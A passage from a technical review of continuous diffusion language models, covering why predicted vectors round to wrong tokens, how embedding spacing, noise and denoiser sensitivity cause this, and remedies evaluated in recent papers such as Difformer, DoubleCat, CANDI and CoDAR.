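The same geometry gives the chance that noise alone causes a rounding error. Davis and colleagues derive the probability that a noisy vector lies closer to one token than another. For equal-length embeddings, it depends on half the distance between the two embeddings divided by the noise level, s. At s = 0.2, a vector that started at "dog" would end up closer to "cat" about 6 percent of the time. At s = 0.1, this would happen less than once in a thousand times.

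The runner-up's boundary isn't always the closest one. For example, the vector could be at (0, 0), with the nearest token at (0.5, 0), the runner-up at (0.5, 0.4) and a third token at (−0.7, 0). The runner-up's boundary would then be 0.2 away, but the third token's would be only 0.1 away, because that token lies in the opposite direction from the nearest token. Measuring stability properly means checking every token in the vocabulary.

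In a model with a full decoder, the boundaries also depend on the surrounding vectors. Du and Ma point out that a vector can be close to its target and still decode to another token. They treat the margin divided by the decoder's sensitivity as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

### Embeddings of unequal length

The formula for noisy embeddings also makes it possible to calculate how much dot-product scoring distorts confidence when embeddings differ in length. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token, the logarithm of a token's probability is

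x·e / s² − ‖e‖² / 2s² + log p(v)

Scoring by the dot product alone drops the middle term. Suppose token A is at (1, 0), token B is at (1.2, 0), and the vector is at (1.05, 0). The vector is 0.05 from A and 0.15 from B, so with s = 0.2 and equal priors, A has a probability of 56 percent. The dot products are 1.05 for A and 1.26 for B. Dividing them by s² and applying a softmax gives B a probability of more than 99 percent. The two rules give different tokens whenever the vector's first coordinate is between 0 and 1.1.

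Dropping the term acts like adding a false prior that favours long embeddings. If rarer words have longer embeddings, as in the work that Buzzard cites, this false prior favours rare words, whereas the true prior favours common ones. A fixed correction for each token could repair the scores at one noise level but not at others, because the missing term depends on s.

When all embeddings have the same length, as in the model of Dieleman and colleagues, the only remaining choice is the multiplier applied to the dot products before the softmax. For unit-length embeddings and equal priors, Davis and colleagues multiply the noisy vector's dot products by α/σ², so the right multiplier grows as the noise shrinks. Omitting it makes the probabilities wrong, though it preserves the ranking of tokens within each position.

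### An average of several embeddings

The formula above applies to the noisy vectors that go into the denoiser. A perfect regression denoiser predicts the probability-weighted average described earlier, which *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) derives for any finite set of points. The offset of this average from the nearest embedding is not random noise, and no value of s describes it.

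If there are only two candidates, with embeddings D apart, and the more likely one has probability p, then the nearest distance is (1 − p)D and the margin is (2p − 1)D². The nearest distance therefore depends on both the denoiser's uncertainty and how far apart the candidates are. A 60–40 split between near-synonyms 0.1 apart gives a distance of 0.04, while a 95–5 split between words 1.5 apart gives 0.075, so the less certain prediction is closer to its token. Dividing the margin by D² gives 2p − 1, which determines p, but this works only with two candidates.

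A third token can remove the connection entirely. In this example, A is at (−1, 0), B is at (1, 0) and C is at (0, 0.1), and the denoiser gives C zero probability. The table shows what happens as the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 1.

| Probability of B | Predicted vector | Nearest token | Nearest distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0, 0) | C | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 60% | (0.2, 0) | C | 0.22 | 0.59 |
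| 75% | (0.5, 0) | B | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90% | (0.8, 0) | B | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 100% | (1, 0) | B | 0 | 1.01 |

At an even split, rounding picks C, to which the denoiser gave no probability. The distance to C is small, and the margin is almost as large as when the denoiser is certain of B. As the probability of B rises from 50 to about 75 percent, C remains the nearest token and the margin shrinks, even though the denoiser is becoming more confident.

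Fixing the lengths of the embeddings doesn't prevent this. With A at (−0.6, 0.8), B at (0.6, 0.8) and C at (0, 1), all three have length 1, and the midpoint of A and B is still closest to C. How often this happens in practice depends on the number of dimensions and how training arranges the embeddings. If 131,072 unit-length embeddings pointed in random directions in 16 dimensions, about 100 unrelated tokens would lie closer to the midpoint of a typical pair than the pair itself. In 768 dimensions, the expected number would be practically zero. Trained embeddings are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that short embeddings with large vocabularies carry much more risk. (Yang and colleagues' model has these dimensions, but its denoiser outputs token probabilities, so it doesn't depend on nearest distance.)

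When all embeddings have length 1, the length of the predicted vector can show uncertainty that the distance to the nearest embedding misses. The expected squared distance from an exact average to the true embedding is 1 minus the average's squared length. In the example just given, the midpoint has length 0.8, so its expected squared error is 0.36, even though its squared distance to C is only 0.04. Davis and colleagues use the one-hot version of this quantity to define "uncommitted" positions. Length is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because an average of near-synonyms has length close to 1 however evenly the probabilities are split, and guidance can change a vector's length for unrelated reasons.

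Averaging can still work. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (2026) reports that a standard sampler produced only correct sequences when it used exact averages, which can be computed for the paper's synthetic data. The sampler recomputes the average at every step, so alternatives can drop out as the noise falls. Rounding the average is risky while several alternatives remain. For example, clamping at an even split between A and B would make the sampler continue from C.

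### One-hot vectors make distance and confidence equivalent

Models that work with one-hot vectors avoid the problem of the third token. An average of one-hot vectors is the list of probabilities, so a token with no probability can never be the nearest. For example, an even split between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which lies 0.71 from each of them and 1.22 from C, at (0, 0, 1).

Agarwal, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Refinement*, prove an exact relationship for this case. They define the rounding error as the sum of the absolute changes when the top token's one-hot vector replaces the list of probabilities:

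rounding error = 2 × (1 − top probability)

Rounding raises the top entry from the top probability to 1 and lowers the other entries, which add up to 1 minus the top probability, to zero. These two changes are the same size, and the error is their sum, so a top probability of 0.6 gives an error of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Any threshold on the error therefore corresponds to exactly one threshold on the top probability. Agarwal and colleagues use this to decide which tokens to keep and which to generate again.

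The result only partly carries over to straight-line distance, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If the top token has 0.6 and a single rival has 0.4, the distance is 0.57. If the top token has 0.55 and thousands of others share the rest, the distance is about 0.45, even though the top probability is lower. The distance margin tracks confidence better because, for one-hot vectors and squared distances, it equals twice the difference between the top two probabilities.

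The equivalence depends on one-hot vectors having enough dimensions to keep every combination of probabilities distinct. Short embeddings have too few, but designers choose them because one-hot vectors need a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and some vocabularies now exceed 200,000 tokens. Training may make short embeddings behave more like one-hot vectors. Davis and colleagues found that cross-entropy spread 768-dimensional embeddings so far apart that noise caused rounding errors almost as often as with one-hot vectors. They tested noise around single embeddings, not averages of several, so the result only indirectly supports treating distance as confidence in a model with short embeddings.

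Even in one-hot space, the result connects distance to the probability the model assigns to a token, not to the chance that the token is correct. A model that gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99 still has a rounding error of only 0.02.

### Why Diffusion-LM's rounding probabilities are overconfident

Diffusion-LM's rounding step outputs probabilities, but Li and colleagues train it only on slightly noisy embeddings of the true words, not on the denoiser's predictions. At best, it therefore learns the formula for embeddings with that much noise. This formula is wrong for the denoiser's predictions because they are averages of embeddings.

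The error can be large, even if the rounding step has learned the formula perfectly. The predicted vector (0.92, 0.24) represents 60 to 40 odds between "dog" and "cat". If s is 0.1 and the priors are equal, its margin of 0.08 gives log-odds of 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, so the rounding step would give "dog" a probability of 98 percent instead of 60. For the even split between A and B in the earlier example, it would give C a probability of nearly 100 percent. A real rounding step may depart from the formula, but its loss does not train it to assign lower confidence to averaged vectors.

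The survey *Diffusion Models for Non-autoregressive Text Generation* (2023) makes the related criticism that recovering a word from its slightly noisy embedding is too easy to guide training well. It describes a replacement called the anchor loss, which Buzzard's model also uses. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rounding step assigns to the true word when given the denoiser's prediction.

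This change could also make the probabilities better calibrated. If the denoiser often outputs (0.92, 0.24), and "dog" is the right word in 60 percent of those cases, the anchor loss is lowest when the rounding step gives "dog" a probability of 60 percent. However, the mismatch between training and generation would remain, and a rounding step that handles one vector at a time cannot distinguish two contexts that lead to the same vector.

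### Why a late vector can sit on the wrong token

By the end of generation, a vector can lie almost exactly on an embedding whether or not the choice of token was right. The formula for noisy embeddings shows why this closeness is weak evidence that the token is right. If a vector lies exactly on "cat", with "dog" as the only alternative and equal priors, the margin is 0.4. At s = 0.5 the probability of "cat" is 69 percent, and at s = 0.1 the odds in its favor are hundreds of millions to one. A vector exactly on "dog" would give "dog" the same figures. As the noise falls, the probability of whichever token the vector is on approaches 1.

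That certainty is justified during training, because a late vector is near "cat" only when the real text contained "cat", with rare exceptions. Davis and colleagues show that positions where the token is still ambiguous become vanishingly rare in training as the noise falls. During generation, no real text determines where the vector lies. The sampler moved it near "cat" because the denoiser had predicted "cat", or something close to it, at earlier steps.

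Davis and colleagues also make this dependence explicit for one-hot models. At every point in generation, the state is a mixture of the starting noise and a weighted average of all the denoiser's past predictions. If the schedule adds signal at a constant rate, then 90 percent of the way through generation, predictions from the first half carry about 11 percent of the weight in that average, and predictions made since the 80 percent mark carry about 56 percent. But the recent predictions were based on states that the earlier ones had shaped. A vector's closeness to "cat" therefore largely reflects the model's earlier predictions and is not independent evidence for them.

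A wrong choice may still be detectable in the sequence as a whole. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* tracks the probability of the entire noisy sequence under the true data distribution. Correct and incorrect runs had similar probabilities for roughly the first 60 percent of generation. After that, the probability of correct runs rose and that of incorrect runs fell towards zero. This calculation requires the true distribution, which is known for synthetic data but not for ordinary language. The distance from one vector to one embedding is no substitute for the probability of the whole sequence.

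We also can't rely on the denoiser to recognise such a sequence. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) studies puzzle-like tasks in which a grid of one-hot vectors must satisfy a set of rules. It proves that once the noise is low enough, the states around an invalid grid lie outside the region where almost all training examples fall. For a grid of 81 cells with nine options each, when the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal, the bound separates only grids with at least 19 wrong cells from the training region. When the noise is a fiftieth as strong, one wrong cell is enough. The denoiser has to extrapolate outside that region, and in the paper's experiments the baseline model often failed to propose a valid grid at all during ordinary sampling. Yet every cell of an invalid grid can lie exactly on a one-hot vector, with a nearest distance of zero and the largest possible margin.

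## Theory: why the predicted vector lands near the wrong token

As already discussed, an average of several candidates can lie next to a token that the denoiser ruled out, and Li and colleagues blamed Diffusion-LM's rounding problems on a loss that gave the final word too little weight. Later papers attribute wrong tokens to the spacing of the embeddings, the amount of noise, the denoiser's behaviour on undecided inputs, the use of a single point to represent each token, and the lack of any step within the diffusion process that commits to a token. Most of the evidence is translation scores and benchmark accuracy, which are clearer evidence that a remedy works than of why it works.

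### Embeddings that are too close together

When two embeddings almost coincide, a tiny error in the predicted vector can change the token. Davis and colleagues explain informally how squared error pulls embeddings together during training, assuming a perfect denoiser. Suppose the odds between "dog" and "cat" are again 60 to 40, and "dog" is the true token. A squared-error training step mainly moves "dog" towards the predicted vector, and so towards "cat", while moving "cat" towards "dog". A cross-entropy step moves "dog" directly away from the predicted vector.

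The rounding term in Diffusion-LM's loss works against this collapse. *Empowering Diffusion Models on the Embedding Space for Text Generation* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) found that the term was too weak and fell to almost zero early in training. The paper's model, Difformer, instead uses the anchor loss, which applies the rounding step to the denoiser's predictions. These predictions contain larger errors than the vectors that Diffusion-LM's term rounds, so rounding them works reliably only if the embeddings are well separated.

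Gao and colleagues measured collapse by the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 if they all point the same way. The table gives their results on German-to-English translation. The distance column is calculated from that similarity, for two embeddings of length 1.

| Training loss | Average similarity | Distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
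| With the rounding term | 0.32 | 1.17 | 27.89 |
| With the anchor loss | 0.03 | 1.39 | 34.48 |

Squared error alone made the model useless. The gap between the other two losses is harder to interpret because the anchor loss also gives the denoiser direct feedback on which token was right, so some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than better spacing. The average could also be close to zero across the vocabulary while some tokens, such as "dog" and "cat", remained very close together.

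Spreading embeddings out does not always help. Davis and colleagues trained models on TinyGSM, a dataset of Python programs that solve school mathematics problems, and counted the generated programs that failed because they referred to a variable that didn't exist. These name errors are a rough sign of wrong tokens. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a model trained only with cross-entropy, which spreads embeddings as far apart as possible, made name errors in 33 percent of programs. A model of the type Yang and colleagues use, which balances the two losses, made them in 42 percent. With 16 dimensions, the cross-entropy model made them in 41 percent and the balanced model in 27 percent. The two designs also use different noise schedules, so spacing may not fully explain these differences.

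### Training inputs that are too easy

Well-separated embeddings can cause a different problem. If the noise is small compared with the spacing, the denoiser can do well in training by returning the nearest embedding at each position and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Gao and colleagues prove that, for randomly placed embeddings, the probability that this shortcut minimises the training loss approaches 1 as the noise shrinks and the number of dimensions grows. The shortcut makes mistakes permanent during generation, because once a vector is near "cat", the denoiser returns "cat" whatever the surrounding words are.

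To measure the risk, they calculate how often the shortcut would give the right token, averaged over the whole noise schedule. Diffusion-LM's schedule scores 77 percent, with a BLEU of 22.70. A common schedule with more noise scores 47 percent, with a BLEU of 32.21. A third schedule also scores 77 percent but has a BLEU of 26.61, so this measure does not fully determine quality.

They also gave the denoiser pure noise at every step, labelled with that step's noise level. Translation quality dropped sharply across nearly half of the schedule, where the input was labelled as nearly clean. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect denoiser should rely on its input when the noise level is low. A better test tracked the quality of the denoiser's predictions during ordinary generation. Quality rose over roughly the first third of the steps and then declined, so the later steps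 made the text worse.

The remedy is to multiply the noise by a constant. With the anchor loss also in place, a factor of 4 reduced the shortcut's accuracy to 15 percent and raised BLEU from 22.70 to 34.48. A factor of 7 gave a slightly lower BLEU of 33.88, because the noise level then hardly changes during generation and the many steps behave almost like one. The extra noise helped more than the anchor loss. BLEU was 16.96 with neither, 22.70 with the anchor loss alone, and 27.89 with the extra noise alone.

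### How often noise makes the wrong token nearest

The decoding error rate is the share of noisy vectors whose nearest embedding belongs to the wrong token. Davis and colleagues calculate it for a slightly different mixing formula from the one given earlier:

noisy vector = (1 − g) × noise + g × embedding

Here g is the signal share, which rises from 0 to 1 during generation. If two embeddings have the same length and are a distance D apart, the chance that the wrong one is nearer is

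Φ(−gD / (2(1 − g)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is the earlier rule, half the distance divided by the noise level s, which here equals (1 − g)/g. With D = 2 and g = 0.5, the chance is Φ(−1), or 16 percent. With g = 0.8 it is Φ(−4), or about 0.003 percent.

The full formula also covers embeddings of different lengths, where rounding a noisy vector directly favours the shorter one. Suppose the true embedding is at (2, 0) and a wrong token's embedding is at (1, 0). With g = 0.5, the signal shrinks to (1, 0), the same point as the wrong embedding, and rounding picks the wrong token 84 percent of the time. Dividing the noisy vector by g before rounding reduces this to 31 percent.

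A real vocabulary has thousands of rivals, and the right token must beat all of them. *CANDI* gives the exact error rate for one-hot vectors and a vocabulary of V tokens:

error rate = 1 − average of Φ(1/s + z)^(V − 1)

Here s is the noise level, and z represents the noise on the right token's entry. The average is over z drawn from a standard bell curve. The table applies the formula to vocabularies in which all embeddings are at right angles to each other and equally far apart. The last column corresponds to GPT-2's vocabulary.

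| Distance D | Signal share g | 1 rival | 26 rivals | 50,256 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 16% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 9% |
| 1.41 (one-hot) | 0.8 | 0.2% | 4% | 59% |

In the last row, the predicted vector is closer to the right token than to any given wrong token 99.8 percent of the time, but with 50,256 wrong tokens, at least one is usually closer. Trained embeddings are not evenly spaced, so a token's closest neighbours will account for a large part of its errors.

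These figures describe the noisy input, not the denoiser's output. The denoiser also receives the other positions, so it can predict "York" after a clear "New" even when the noisy vector for "York" is closer to another token. According to *CANDI*, the harm comes when so many positions are unrecognisable that no such context is left. When the noise is low enough for most tokens to be recognisable, removing it is too easy to teach the model much about moving the vectors at several positions together. *CANDI* therefore keeps some positions clean during training and adds noise to the rest.

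### A denoiser that must change its answer sharply

Late in generation, a perfect denoiser has to be extremely sensitive to small differences in its input. Davis and colleagues show this for one-hot vectors. With the other positions held fixed, the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" change by

g / (1 − g)² × change in the gap between their two entries

Suppose the odds are 60 to 40 for "dog", and the gap shifts by 0.05 in favour of "cat". At g = 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and the probability of "dog" falls to 58 percent. At g = 0.9 the multiplier is 90, and the probability falls to less than 2 percent, although the shift is only half the noise's standard deviation.

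The denoiser's total slope at one position, the sum of its sensitivities to each entry of the vector, is g / (1 − g)² times 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a 60–40 split, that is about 1 at g = 0.5, 43 at g = 0.9 and more than 4,700 at g = 0.99. The slope grows without limit as g approaches 1 if the probabilities stay split. For data that follow a bell curve, and for many other continuous distributions, the slope in any direction is at most 1/g, which is 1.1 at g = 0.9. Davis and colleagues suggest that this limit is one reason gaps in training do less damage in image models.

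The denoiser is trained on few positions where the slope is steepest. A position counts as undecided when 1 minus the squared length is at least some threshold. With equal priors, the share of undecided positions is at most twice the decoding error rate divided by that threshold. At a decoding error rate of 0.1 percent, at most about 0.4 percent of positions can be at least as undecided as a 60–40 split.

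Generation passes through such states much more often than training does. The sampler follows the denoiser's predictions, which always keep some probability on other tokens, whereas the training inputs point to a single true token. The network therefore has to extrapolate in the region where the correct answer changes fastest, and a slightly misplaced boundary gives a different token. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* describes a similar failure. Over a critical range of noise levels, the noisy data form separate clusters, and the sampler sometimes enters the sparse regions between them. Combining self-conditioning with a different update rule in that range improved the quality of generated text, code and proteins.

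Davis and colleagues' remedy, DoubleCat, adds in-between states to the training data by mixing the true one-hot vector with a randomly drawn list of probabilities, then adding Gaussian noise. The true token's share of the mixture rises to 1 as the noise disappears. Unlike self-conditioning, DoubleCat does not require an extra run of the network during training. The table shows the best results on TinyGSM across several sampling settings, with 256 steps. The last column is the share of programs with name errors.

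| Method | Accuracy | Programs that run | Name errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot model | 4.42% | 50.91% | 48.07% |
| With self-conditioning | 8.34% | 61.79% | 37.60% |
| With clean positions (*CANDI*) | 9.63% | 69.22% | 29.26% |
| With DoubleCat | 16.00% | 69.67% | 30.02% |
| With DoubleCat and self-conditioning | 20.77% | 75.21% | 24.34% |
| With DoubleCat and clean positions | 32.90% | 89.23% | 10.39% |
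| Best discrete diffusion model | 33.74% | 91.96% | 7.81% |

DoubleCat more than triples the accuracy of the one-hot model. It does best with the ordinary sampler, without the random list, so the change helps by altering what the network learns. Adding clean positions doubles the accuracy again and cuts name errors by two thirds, which suggests that unrecognisable neighbours are a separate problem from undecided states.

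An ablation with a different mixing schedule supports the emphasis on in-between states. Mixing in a random list of probabilities gave 11.30 percent accuracy, compared with 8.49 percent for a single random token. But DoubleCat's mixtures only loosely resemble real undecided states. A random list spreads its probability thinly over 151,680 tokens, so each mixture combines the true token with a tiny amount of every other token, whereas a generated vector is more likely to lie between a few plausible words. Accuracy also does not directly measure how often a small error flipped a token.

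### A token as a region, not a point

Rounding assigns a region of space to each token, but squared error is zero only at the token's embedding. *Discrete Modeling via Boundary Conditional Diffusion Processes* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this mismatch leads to wrong tokens. In the running example, the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is 0.32 from "dog". A vector 0.4 from "dog" toward "cat" rounds to "cat", while a vector 0.4 away in the opposite direction still rounds to "dog", even though both have a squared error of 0.16.

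For each training example, their method calculates the point where increasing noise would move the embedding out of its token's region. It starts the noisy path at or near that point instead of at the embedding, and adjusts the generation steps to match. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how far the start moves towards the boundary. They use 1 for translation, where the source sentence gives the model strong guidance, and 0.5 for summarisation.

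The method builds on Difformer. The table shows BLEU scores on two translation tasks, with 20 denoising steps for the diffusion models. The two papers compute BLEU differently, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Model | German to English | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| Difformer | 31.58 | 30.08 |
| New training path only | 33.02 | 32.86 |
| New training path and generation steps | 33.42 | 33.15 |
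| Autoregressive model | 34.31 | 34.05 |

Most of the gain comes from the change to training. Image experiments with learned embeddings showed a similar pattern. As the setting rose from 0 to 0.5, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images fell from 19.26 to 10.99.

It is less clear that the shape of the regions explains these gains. The main loss still measures squared distance to the embedding, so the regions affect the inputs but not that target. The change also makes the inputs harder to denoise. Once an input on one of these paths leaves the true token's region, adding more of the same noise never brings it back. With the setting at 1, almost every noisy input lies on the boundary or in another token's region, so returning the nearest embedding no longer works as a shortcut. This has much the same effect as Difformer's extra noise, applied to each example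 individually.

In the same experiment, 52 percent of the denoiser's one-step predictions on the German-to-English test set landed in the right token's region, even though rounding the noisy inputs directly would almost never give the right token.

### No commitment within the diffusion process

Even a perfect continuous process needs a separate rounding step. *Sticky Jump Diffusions* (Jutras-Dubé, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why by describing a process that does not need one. During training, each token stays on its embedding for a random time, then jumps to a noisy point and drifts. Generation reverses this, so each vector drifts, then jumps onto an embedding and stays there.

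The rate of sticking follows from a balance. At every noise level, the flow onto an embedding in generation must equal the flow off it in training. In the simplest version, all tokens leave at the same rate, and

sticking rate = leaving rate × S / (1 − S)

where S is the share of tokens that have not yet left. If 30 percent are still on their embeddings, the sticking rate is 0.43 times the leaving rate. In ordinary continuous diffusion, every vector leaves its embedding as soon as the noise begins. S is then zero at every noise level, and so is the sticking rate. No vector ever jumps onto an embedding, and a decoder or a nearest-embedding rule has to choose the token from outside the process. *CoDAR* (2026) adds that this outside step often treats each position separately and so ignores useful context.

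Jutras-Dubé and colleagues compared committing to tokens during generation with rounding them all at the end, using the same network design, embeddings and training budget. They tested both on Text8, a dataset of English text split into characters. The share of valid words of at least five letters was 1.8 to 2.3 times as high when the model committed during generation. That method also did better with 32 steps than final rounding did with 128.

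This comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding late, because fixing a character early also gives its neighbours a clean input, which is the benefit *CANDI* aims for. The need for an outside rounding step also does not by itself produce errors, since a vector very close to the right embedding rounds correctly. That need explains why final vectors lie slightly off the embeddings better than it explains why they lie near the wrong ones.

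In the version used for all the paper's experiments, the chance that an uncommitted position commits at a given step depends only on the noise level. The vector's distance from an embedding and the network's confidence don't affect it, so sticking is not a sign of confidence either.

### Which errors leave a trace

Crowded embeddings affect the margin but not the nearest distance. If two embeddings are 0.14 apart, a vector on one of them has a margin of at most 0.02, while a vector halfway between them is only 0.07 from either. But the margin is just as small when the token is right. The argument about regions is also a reason to use the margin rather than the nearest distance, though the distance to the boundary is better still.

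When noise makes the wrong token nearest, the noisy vector's margin early in generation is small for its noise level. The noise is gone by the last step, so a low margin then must have another cause.

A sharp flip in the denoiser is almost undetectable from a single prediction. In the example at g = 0.9, a small shift takes "dog" from 60 percent to less than 2 percent. The new prediction is 0.02 from the one-hot vector for "cat", with a margin of 1.93 out of a possible 2. Recording every step could reveal that the preferred token had changed. Errors are even harder to detect if the denoiser has learned to return the nearest embedding, since its predictions would have a nearest distance of zero whether the token was right or wrong. Without built-in commitment, predictions instead stay a small distance from the nearest embedding at both right and wrong positions.

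Measurements on ELF's final vectors are consistent with this explanation. Du and Ma found that a simple readout disagreed with the model's full decoder on 9.69 percent of tokens in the lowest fifth of logit margins, and on at most 0.45 percent of the others. The simple readout disagreed with the decoder on 23.36 percent of tokens where embedding lookup also disagreed with it, and on 0.60 percent elsewhere. Low margins therefore mark tokens where the choice of rounding method matters, but these are not necessarily tokens the denoiser got wrong.

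## Controlled tests: recovering known tokens from their vectors

When generated text contains a wrong word, the denoiser may have produced a vector for the wrong word, or the rounding step may have mapped a good vector to the wrong token. A recovery test isolates rounding by leaving the denoiser out. Researchers turn real text into vectors, pass them to a decoder and count how many of the original tokens come back. *CoDAR*, which appeared in March 2026, uses such a test to argue that rounding is a main reason continuous models fell behind discrete ones.

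### The cost of reading each vector alone

To calculate the cost of rounding each position separately, *CoDAR* uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a token remains once the decoder has seen certain vectors. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For a passage of L tokens,

extra loss = H(token 1 | vector 1) + … + H(token L | vector L) − H(all tokens | all vectors)

The loss is cross-entropy for the whole text. The formula compares the best possible decoder that uses each vector alone with the best possible decoder that uses all the vectors together.

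Suppose a two-word text is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the first vector clearly stands for "New" but the second lies halfway between "York" and "Angeles", a decoder that reads only the second vector still has one bit of uncertainty, even though reading the first would identify the second word as "York".

A different loss arises if both vectors lie halfway between the corresponding words of "New York" and "Los Angeles". A decoder that uses both vectors together still has one bit of uncertainty about which city is right, but it can keep the words of each name together. A decoder that treats the positions separately has one bit of uncertainty at each, or two in total. If it draws each word at random, it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

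The size of either loss in practice depends on the vectors, so it has to be measured by experiment and can't be determined from the formula alone. If every vector identifies its own token, all the terms in the formula are zero and reading each vector alone works perfectly.

### The recovery test

*CoDAR* compares two decoders. One is a linear classifier, a single matrix that turns one vector into a score for every token. The other is a Transformer that recovers the tokens from left to right, using all the vectors and the tokens it has already recovered. The table shows the share of tokens each decoder got right.

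| Decoder | 64 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 15.4% | 29.7% |
| Transformer decoder | 84.1% | 91.5% |

The gap is huge, but the paper leaves out details needed to interpret it: which embeddings the test used, whether noise was added to them, and how the linear classifier was trained. The paper's generation experiments use Qwen3-Embedding, with 64 numbers per vector by default, so the test probably used it too. Those experiments also train the Transformer decoder on slightly noisy vectors. If the test vectors were noisy and the linear classifier was trained only on clean ones, part of the gap would come from the difference in training rather than from context.

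The share of recovered tokens also doesn't reflect the loss from treating tokens as independent. When both vectors in the example lie halfway, a decoder that picks one of the two cities gets both words right half the time and neither right otherwise, so it averages one correct word. A decoder that picks each word separately also averages one. The gap in the table must have other causes, such as information in the neighbouring vectors, or patterns within a single vector that one matrix cannot pick out. The test did not include a larger network that reads one vector at a time, which would have helped to separate these causes.

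### Why a vector may not identify its own token

The linear classifier's poor result is less surprising given the design of Qwen3-Embedding. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to represent a whole text by one vector, for uses such as search. This vector is the network's final output at a marker added to the end of the text. Training pulls the vectors of a query and a relevant document together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The option to shorten the vectors also applies to this single output.

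This training doesn't require the vector at "York" to identify "York". The network also began as a language model, which uses its output at each position to predict the next token, so the vector at "New" may contain more information about "York" than about "New". Each vector depends on all the tokens up to its position, so later vectors can also contain evidence about a token, which the Transformer decoder can use but the linear classifier can't.

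Vectors may still contain information that a linear classifier recovers poorly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in language models of this general type, different texts almost always produce different vectors, and gives a method for recovering the text from them. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the text is "a b". The program runs the model on each of the three tokens and keeps "a", because it reproduces the first vector. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" to match the second vector.

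*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a related method on GPT-2's final-layer vectors. At each position, the program searches for an input vector that reproduces the observed output, then tests the tokens with the closest embeddings. With its most thorough settings, it recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token passages exactly. In a separate comparison, the program released by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 passages. The vectors contained the information needed to recover the text, but extracting it took many runs of the original network.

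The search also gives an unusually clear sign of errors. Słowikowski and Majewski run each chosen token back through GPT-2 and compare the result with the observed vector. By the end of a passage, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger if the passage contained an error. Unlike nearest distance, this check tests whether the token could have produced the vector. But it requires exact vectors, and a denoiser's vector contains errors, so even the right token would leave a mismatch. The guarantee of distinct vectors also applies only to complete vectors, not to versions shortened to 64 numbers.

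### When one vector is enough

CoDAR's recovery figures do not apply to Diffusion-LM. Diffusion-LM's clean static embeddings are exact entries in the model's table, so looking them up recovers every token without training or context, provided no two tokens share an embedding. A linear classifier could also recover every token, using dot products with the length correction described earlier. The 15.4 percent figure therefore reflects the vectors in CoDAR's test, not a general weakness of linear classifiers.

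Diffusion-LM has difficulty rounding because its predicted vectors can lie between word embeddings. CoDAR's formula also applies to these vectors, and the extra loss could be substantial. Measuring that loss would require adding noise to real text, collecting the denoiser's predictions, and decoding the same predictions with both a nearest-embedding rule and a contextual decoder.

Contextual embeddings can also be easy to decode one at a time. *TEncDM* (Shabalin, Meshchaninov et al., 2024) builds a diffusion model on BERT's output vectors and reports that a basic linear decoder recovers tokens from them with high accuracy. BERT's training may explain the contrast with Qwen3-Embedding, since BERT learns to fill in hidden words by predicting each one from the output vector at its position.

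They then gave four decoders the same vectors, generated by a model trained on short stories. Two decoders were small two-layer networks that read each position alone, and two were Transformers. The table shows the perplexity of the resulting text under GPT-2 Large.

| Decoder | Trained on clean vectors | Trained on noisy vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each position alone | 39.7 | 31.2 |
| Transformer, reads all positions | 34.2 | 29.1 |

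Context helped, but training on noisy vectors helped more. The position-by-position decoder trained with noise did better than the Transformer trained without it, which makes the training details missing from *CoDAR* more important. The result also suggests that context helps only modestly when the vectors already identify most of their tokens.

Du and Ma report that a linear readout makes the same choice as ELF's full decoder for about 97 percent of generated tokens. The full decoder recovers clean text perfectly. These results also suggest that errors are more likely to come from the vectors the denoiser produces than from rounding.

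### CoDAR's decoder and the text it writes

CoDAR addresses this by letting the denoiser work entirely with vectors and leaving the choice of words to a separate autoregressive decoder. This decoder has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with an added mechanism for using the vectors. At each position, it computes probabilities from the words already written and all the final vectors. In the example with two halfway vectors, it could choose "Los" and then give "Angeles" a high probability.

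The decoder learns from real text, with a little Gaussian noise added to each vector so that it tolerates small errors. It does not train on the denoiser's output, so the mismatch between training and generation remains.

The decoder also has a temperature setting like that of autoregressive models, which a plain nearest-embedding rule lacks. The setting works as it does in stochastic clamping, but uses the decoder's probabilities instead of distances. At a temperature of 1, the decoder samples from those probabilities unchanged.

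The next table gives results for 1,000 passages in the style of OpenWebText. Perplexity again comes from GPT-2 Large. Diversity is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences, so higher values mean less repetition.

| Text | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 16.75 | 0.219 |
| Real text, turned into vectors and decoded | 25.07 | 0.228 |
| Pure noise, decoded | 14.24 | 0.038 |
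| CoDAR, temperature 0 | 47.71 | 0.166 |
| CoDAR, temperature 0.25 | 50.68 | 0.194 |
| CoDAR, temperature 0.5 | 66.31 | 0.267 |
| CoDAR, temperature 1 | 164.90 | 0.484 |
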